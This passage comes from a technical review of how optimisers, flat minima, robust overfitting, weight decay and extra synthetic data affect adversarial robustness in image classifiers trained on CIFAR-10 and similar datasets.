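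Yan and colleagues set the weight decay coefficient to 0.0005, except for AdamW on the transformers, where they used 0.02 for stability. Even with the same coefficient, the regularising effect of weight decay depends on the optimiser, as in the earlier linear example.

SGD may also have performed worse than it could have. Rice and colleagues reached 56.8% robust accuracy with a 28-layer Wide ResNet and ordinary adversarial training, measured with 10-step PGD. Against 100-step PGD, the 34-layer Wide ResNets of Yan and colleagues reached 46.5% with SGD and 49.4% with Muon. A longer attack lowers accuracy somewhat, but it probably doesn't explain a gap of 7 to 10 points. SGD's best result also got worse as the convolutional networks grew, whereas Rice and colleagues found that wider networks were more robust. Muon's lead on the Wide ResNets may therefore be partly because it tolerated these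 settings better.

The attacks are less of a concern. For WRN-34-10, Yan and colleagues also list results under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, but these match their main results to two decimal places for all three optimisers, so they add no independent check. Two other attacks with 100 steps each also ranked Muon first, SGD second and AdamW third.

### Does each optimiser suit a particular attack?

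If the linear theory carried over to deep networks, an optimiser's advantage should depend on the norm of the attack. Yan and colleagues trained separate copies of WRN-34-10 against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, which allows a rough test. At the last checkpoint, Muon beat SGD by 6.6 points under ℓ∞ attacks, 6.3 under ℓ2 attacks and 7.1 under ℓ1 attacks, in each case against the attack used in training. It was also 3 to 4 points more accurate on clean images. An advantage of about the same size everywhere looks more like better training in general than a match between two norms. (The best checkpoints are less suitable for this test, because Yan and colleagues chose them by ℓ∞ robustness even when they trained against other attacks.)

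Their own explanation concerns the spectral norm, or largest stretching factor, of each weight matrix. A small spectral norm in every layer limits how far an attack can move the output. Just as AdamW limits the size of each weight, Muon with weight decay limits the spectral norm to about 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient, unless the norm started higher. For λ = 0.0005, the limit is about 2,000.

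This upper bound is too loose to explain the results. The largest spectral norms that Yan and colleagues measured were between about 1 and 55 for all three optimisers. SGD often had smaller norms than Muon, and on PreActResNet-18 AdamW had the smallest, though it was the least robust of the three. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and present it as a guarantee of stability.

A second measurement, the condition number, fits the robustness results better. A matrix's condition number is its largest stretching factor divided by its smallest. On PreActResNet-18, the average over the layers stayed near 5 with SGD and Muon but rose to about 50 with AdamW. This is a correlation across three optimisers on one architecture, and the higher condition number could be a symptom of whatever made AdamW less robust.

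### Optimisers in standard training

The optimiser also affects robustness when training uses only clean images. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, compared SGD with methods such as Adam that give each weight its own step size. The networks differed little in accuracy on clean data but much more in robustness, where SGD did better. According to Yan and colleagues, the paper's explanation is that SGD produces networks with smaller Lipschitz constants, meaning their outputs change less for a given change in the input.

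*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) proved that, on one constructed learning problem, SGD's solution resists both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks better than the solution that adaptive methods find. The linear theory alone would not suggest that SGD is more robust to every attack, since Adam's bias towards a large ℓ1 margin should help it against ℓ1 attacks.

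Practitioners have also long preferred SGD for adversarial training. Yan and colleagues cite *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang et al., 2021) for the finding that Adam and AdamW perform worse than SGD. Their own experiments mostly agree, but AdamW beat SGD by about 1.5 points on WRN-34-20.

### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues call the rise in robust test error late in training "robust overfitting". They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to a minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end. The table shows the same pattern on other data.

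| Data | Attack | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

More gradual learning-rate schedules made the error curves smoother but didn't prevent the rise in error, and none matched the lowest error of the schedule with sudden cuts. Larger networks didn't prevent the rise either. They were more robust at both the best and the last checkpoint, but a wide gap between the two remained.

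Robust overfitting had distorted comparisons between training methods. The published robust error of TRADES, 43.4%, came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, the error was 50.6%. Ordinary adversarial training with early stopping did as well as TRADES. The stopping time can be chosen without the test set. On PreActResNet-18, the checkpoint chosen with a validation set of 1,000 images had a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest test error.

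Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that implicit bias may explain this. In their experiment on the digits 2 and 7, robust overfitting occurred with gradient descent but not with sign descent. They think it plausible that an optimiser's bias takes effect late in training and then helps or harms robustness, depending on the optimiser.

Linear models suggest one way an optimiser could harm robustness. Late in training, the model drifts towards the largest margin, and in experiments by Donhauser and colleagues this drift made logistic regression less robust on new data.

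If the same thing happens in deep networks, the amount of overfitting should depend on the optimiser, and it does in Yan and colleagues' experiments. Between the best and last checkpoints on PreActResNet-18, robust accuracy fell by 4.1 points with SGD, 1.0 with AdamW and 0.2 with Muon. On ViT-B, however, it fell by 10.4 points with Muon and 4.8 with SGD. An implicit bias that varies with the architecture could produce this pattern, but so could a difference in speed. Muon lowers the training loss faster than the other two, so by epoch 100 it may be further into the overfitting phase on some networks. Comparing the optimisers at equal robust training loss, rather than at equal epochs, would help separate the two explanations.

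In the linear case, a ridge penalty stops the harmful drift. Rice and colleagues found that in deep networks, ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties reduced robust overfitting but couldn't remove it without making the fit much worse overall, which counts against a simple version of the proposal. With the best penalty strengths, the final robust error was 53.0% for ℓ1 and 55.2% for ℓ2, compared with 46.9% for early stopping.

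When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by a standard classifier, the steady rise in robust error largely disappeared. The error still fluctuated a great deal from epoch to epoch, and averaged 47.1% at the end of training. So any bias the optimiser has late in training seems to seriously harm robustness only when the training set is small for the task.

### Training for flat minima

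Another approach is to look for a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured how much the robust loss rises when the weights change. They found that networks with flatter robust loss tended to have a smaller robust generalisation gap, and that flatness declined during robust overfitting.

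Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) optimises directly for flat minima. At each step it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Adversarial weight perturbation, which Dongxian Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a similar perturbation of the weights to adversarial training, which already perturbs the inputs.

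SAM is hard to classify as either implicit or explicit regularisation. It looks like an optimiser, but it changes the objective, approximately minimising the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights. Its regularisation is explicit by the definition used so far because the preference is part of the objective, although that objective contains no penalty on the size of the weights.

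Yan and colleagues found almost no robust overfitting with SAM on WRN-34-10. Its ℓ∞ robust accuracy was 46.08% at the best checkpoint and 46.20% at the last, compared with 44.11% and 37.23% for SGD. On ViT-B, SAM was less robust than SGD and Muon at the best checkpoint (28.08%) but more robust than both at the last (28.52%). SAM needs two gradient computations per step, but in one comparison it trained only 12% slower than Muon because computing the attacks takes most of the training time.

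### Why flatness is not enough

Results like these might suggest that a flat minimum guarantees robustness. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, proved that it does so only close to the points where someone has measured it. They studied the final layer of a network, which multiplies a vector of internal features φ by a weight matrix w and turns the resulting scores into class probabilities ŷ. For a single example under the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, their measure of sharpness is

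‖w‖² × Σⱼ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) × ‖φ‖².

The middle factor depends on the network's confidence. With two classes, it is 0.5 when both have a probability of 50% and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 99%. The formula doesn't include the true label, so the region around a confident network is equally flat whether the network is right or wrong.

Walter and colleagues measured sharpness during PGD attacks on a normally trained network. As an attack moved a CIFAR-10 image across the decision boundary, sharpness peaked at the boundary, where the network was least certain, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The adversarial example ended up in a large flat region on the wrong side, which they call the "uncanny valley".

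In another experiment, they multiplied the final layer's weights by a constant s. This changes the network's confidence but not which class has the highest score, so it can't make any image harder to misclassify, just as rescaling a linear classifier's weights leaves its margin unchanged. With s = 50, the loss along an attack stayed almost constant and then shot up, whereas with s = 0.5 it rose steadily from the first step. A larger s therefore made the network look flatter and its loss look more stable near each image, without improving robust accuracy.

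Walter and colleagues proved that, near a minimum, an ℓ2 attack of size δ increases the loss by at most the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to δ² times the sharpness, and the second is proportional to δ³ and doesn't depend on sharpness. Flatness shrinks only the first term, so even with zero sharpness the guarantee would hold only within a finite radius. In practice, the radius was too small to rule out a change of label.

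These results are compatible with those of Stutz and colleagues, who measured the flatness of the robust loss. That loss is computed on the worst input within the attacker's reach, so it is high if the network is confidently wrong anywhere in that range. Walter and colleagues studied networks trained only on clean images, and that training doesn't penalise confident errors on nearby inputs.

### How sharpness changes during adversarial training

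Adversarial training also changes sharpness without any special optimiser. Feng and Paudice define sharpness as the largest curvature of the loss in any direction in weight space. In ordinary training with full-batch gradient descent, sharpness usually rises until it reaches 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays near that value, a pattern called the edge of stability. The threshold is 2/η because each step along a direction with curvature s multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηs. If s is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the steps overshoot by more each time.

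In adversarial training, Feng and Paudice found that sharpness first rose in the same way, but then oscillated with a long downward trend to values well below 2/η. This happened on CIFAR-10 in fully connected networks, convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Small random perturbations of the images gave nearly the same curve as ordinary training, so the changing inputs alone did not cause the difference.

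They reproduced the contrast in a model with two parameters, x and y, whose prediction is (x + δ)y and whose target is 0. Without an attack, every point where x or y is zero fits perfectly, and gradient descent settles where y is not zero and the sharpness is close to 2/η. An attacker who can choose δ can raise the loss whenever y is not zero, so training drives y to zero. The sharpness there is (|x| + c)², where c is the attack radius, and gradient descent also brings x close to zero. For η = 0.01, the final sharpness is close to 200 without an attack and near zero with a weak one.

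The attack and the step size thus lead gradient descent to flatter solutions than it would otherwise find. The experiments don't settle whether this makes networks more robust on new images. They used the squared loss, full batches and a constant step size, whereas robust overfitting usually appears after a cut in the learning rate. Sharpness on the training images also declined over a long period, but robust test error tends to rise late in training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that flatter solutions are always more robust.

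### Weight decay, data and model size

The designer sets the remaining factors explicitly. The table compares their effects with those of the optimiser on CIFAR-10, under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. The figures compare best checkpoints, except in the row on stopping time.

| Change | Network | Gain in robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW to SGD | PreActResNet-18 | 6.2 points | Yan and colleagues |
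| Muon to SGD | PreActResNet-18 | 2.0 points | Yan and colleagues |
| SGD to Muon | WRN-34-10 | 2.6 points | Yan and colleagues |
| Last to best checkpoint | WRN-28-10 | 8.2 points | Rice and colleagues |
| Tuned ℓ2 penalty | PreActResNet-18 | 0.3 points | Rice and colleagues |
| 500,000 extra images | PreActResNet-18 | 6.5 points | Rice and colleagues |
| Larger network | PreActResNet-18 to WRN-28-10 | 3.5 points | Rice and colleagues |

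Tuning the ℓ2 penalty added little once early stopping was in place, but weight decay can still matter. Pang and colleagues reported in *Bag of Tricks* that a slightly different weight decay could reduce robust accuracy by more than 7%, about as much as the worst choice of optimiser reduced it on PreActResNet-18. This is another reason for caution about optimiser comparisons that don't tune weight decay for each optimiser.

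The gain from extra images is slightly overstated, because robust error fluctuated so much between epochs that the best epoch's result was partly due to luck. But later work with far more data has produced much larger gains. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that a WRN-28-10 trained with images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, reached 67.31% accuracy under AutoAttack and 92.44% on clean images. The paper's experiments used up to 50 million synthetic images.

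Rice and colleagues reached 56.8% with the same architecture using PGD, usually a weaker attack than AutoAttack. The improvement is therefore probably more than 10 points, although other parts of the training recipe also changed in the meantime. Tsilivis and colleagues also observe that recent advances rely mainly on extreme amounts of synthetic data.

Changes to the training objective add less on top of this. The 2026 paper also uses the diffusion model's internal representations as an extra training signal, which raised robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.72% to 36.27% on CIFAR-100.

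*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an earlier study of Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy grew with data and model size but levelled off near 90%. This was partly because some perturbations within the allowed radius change an image so much that people misclassify it too. In that study, better synthetic images made training more efficient, while poor ones limited the benefit of a larger dataset.
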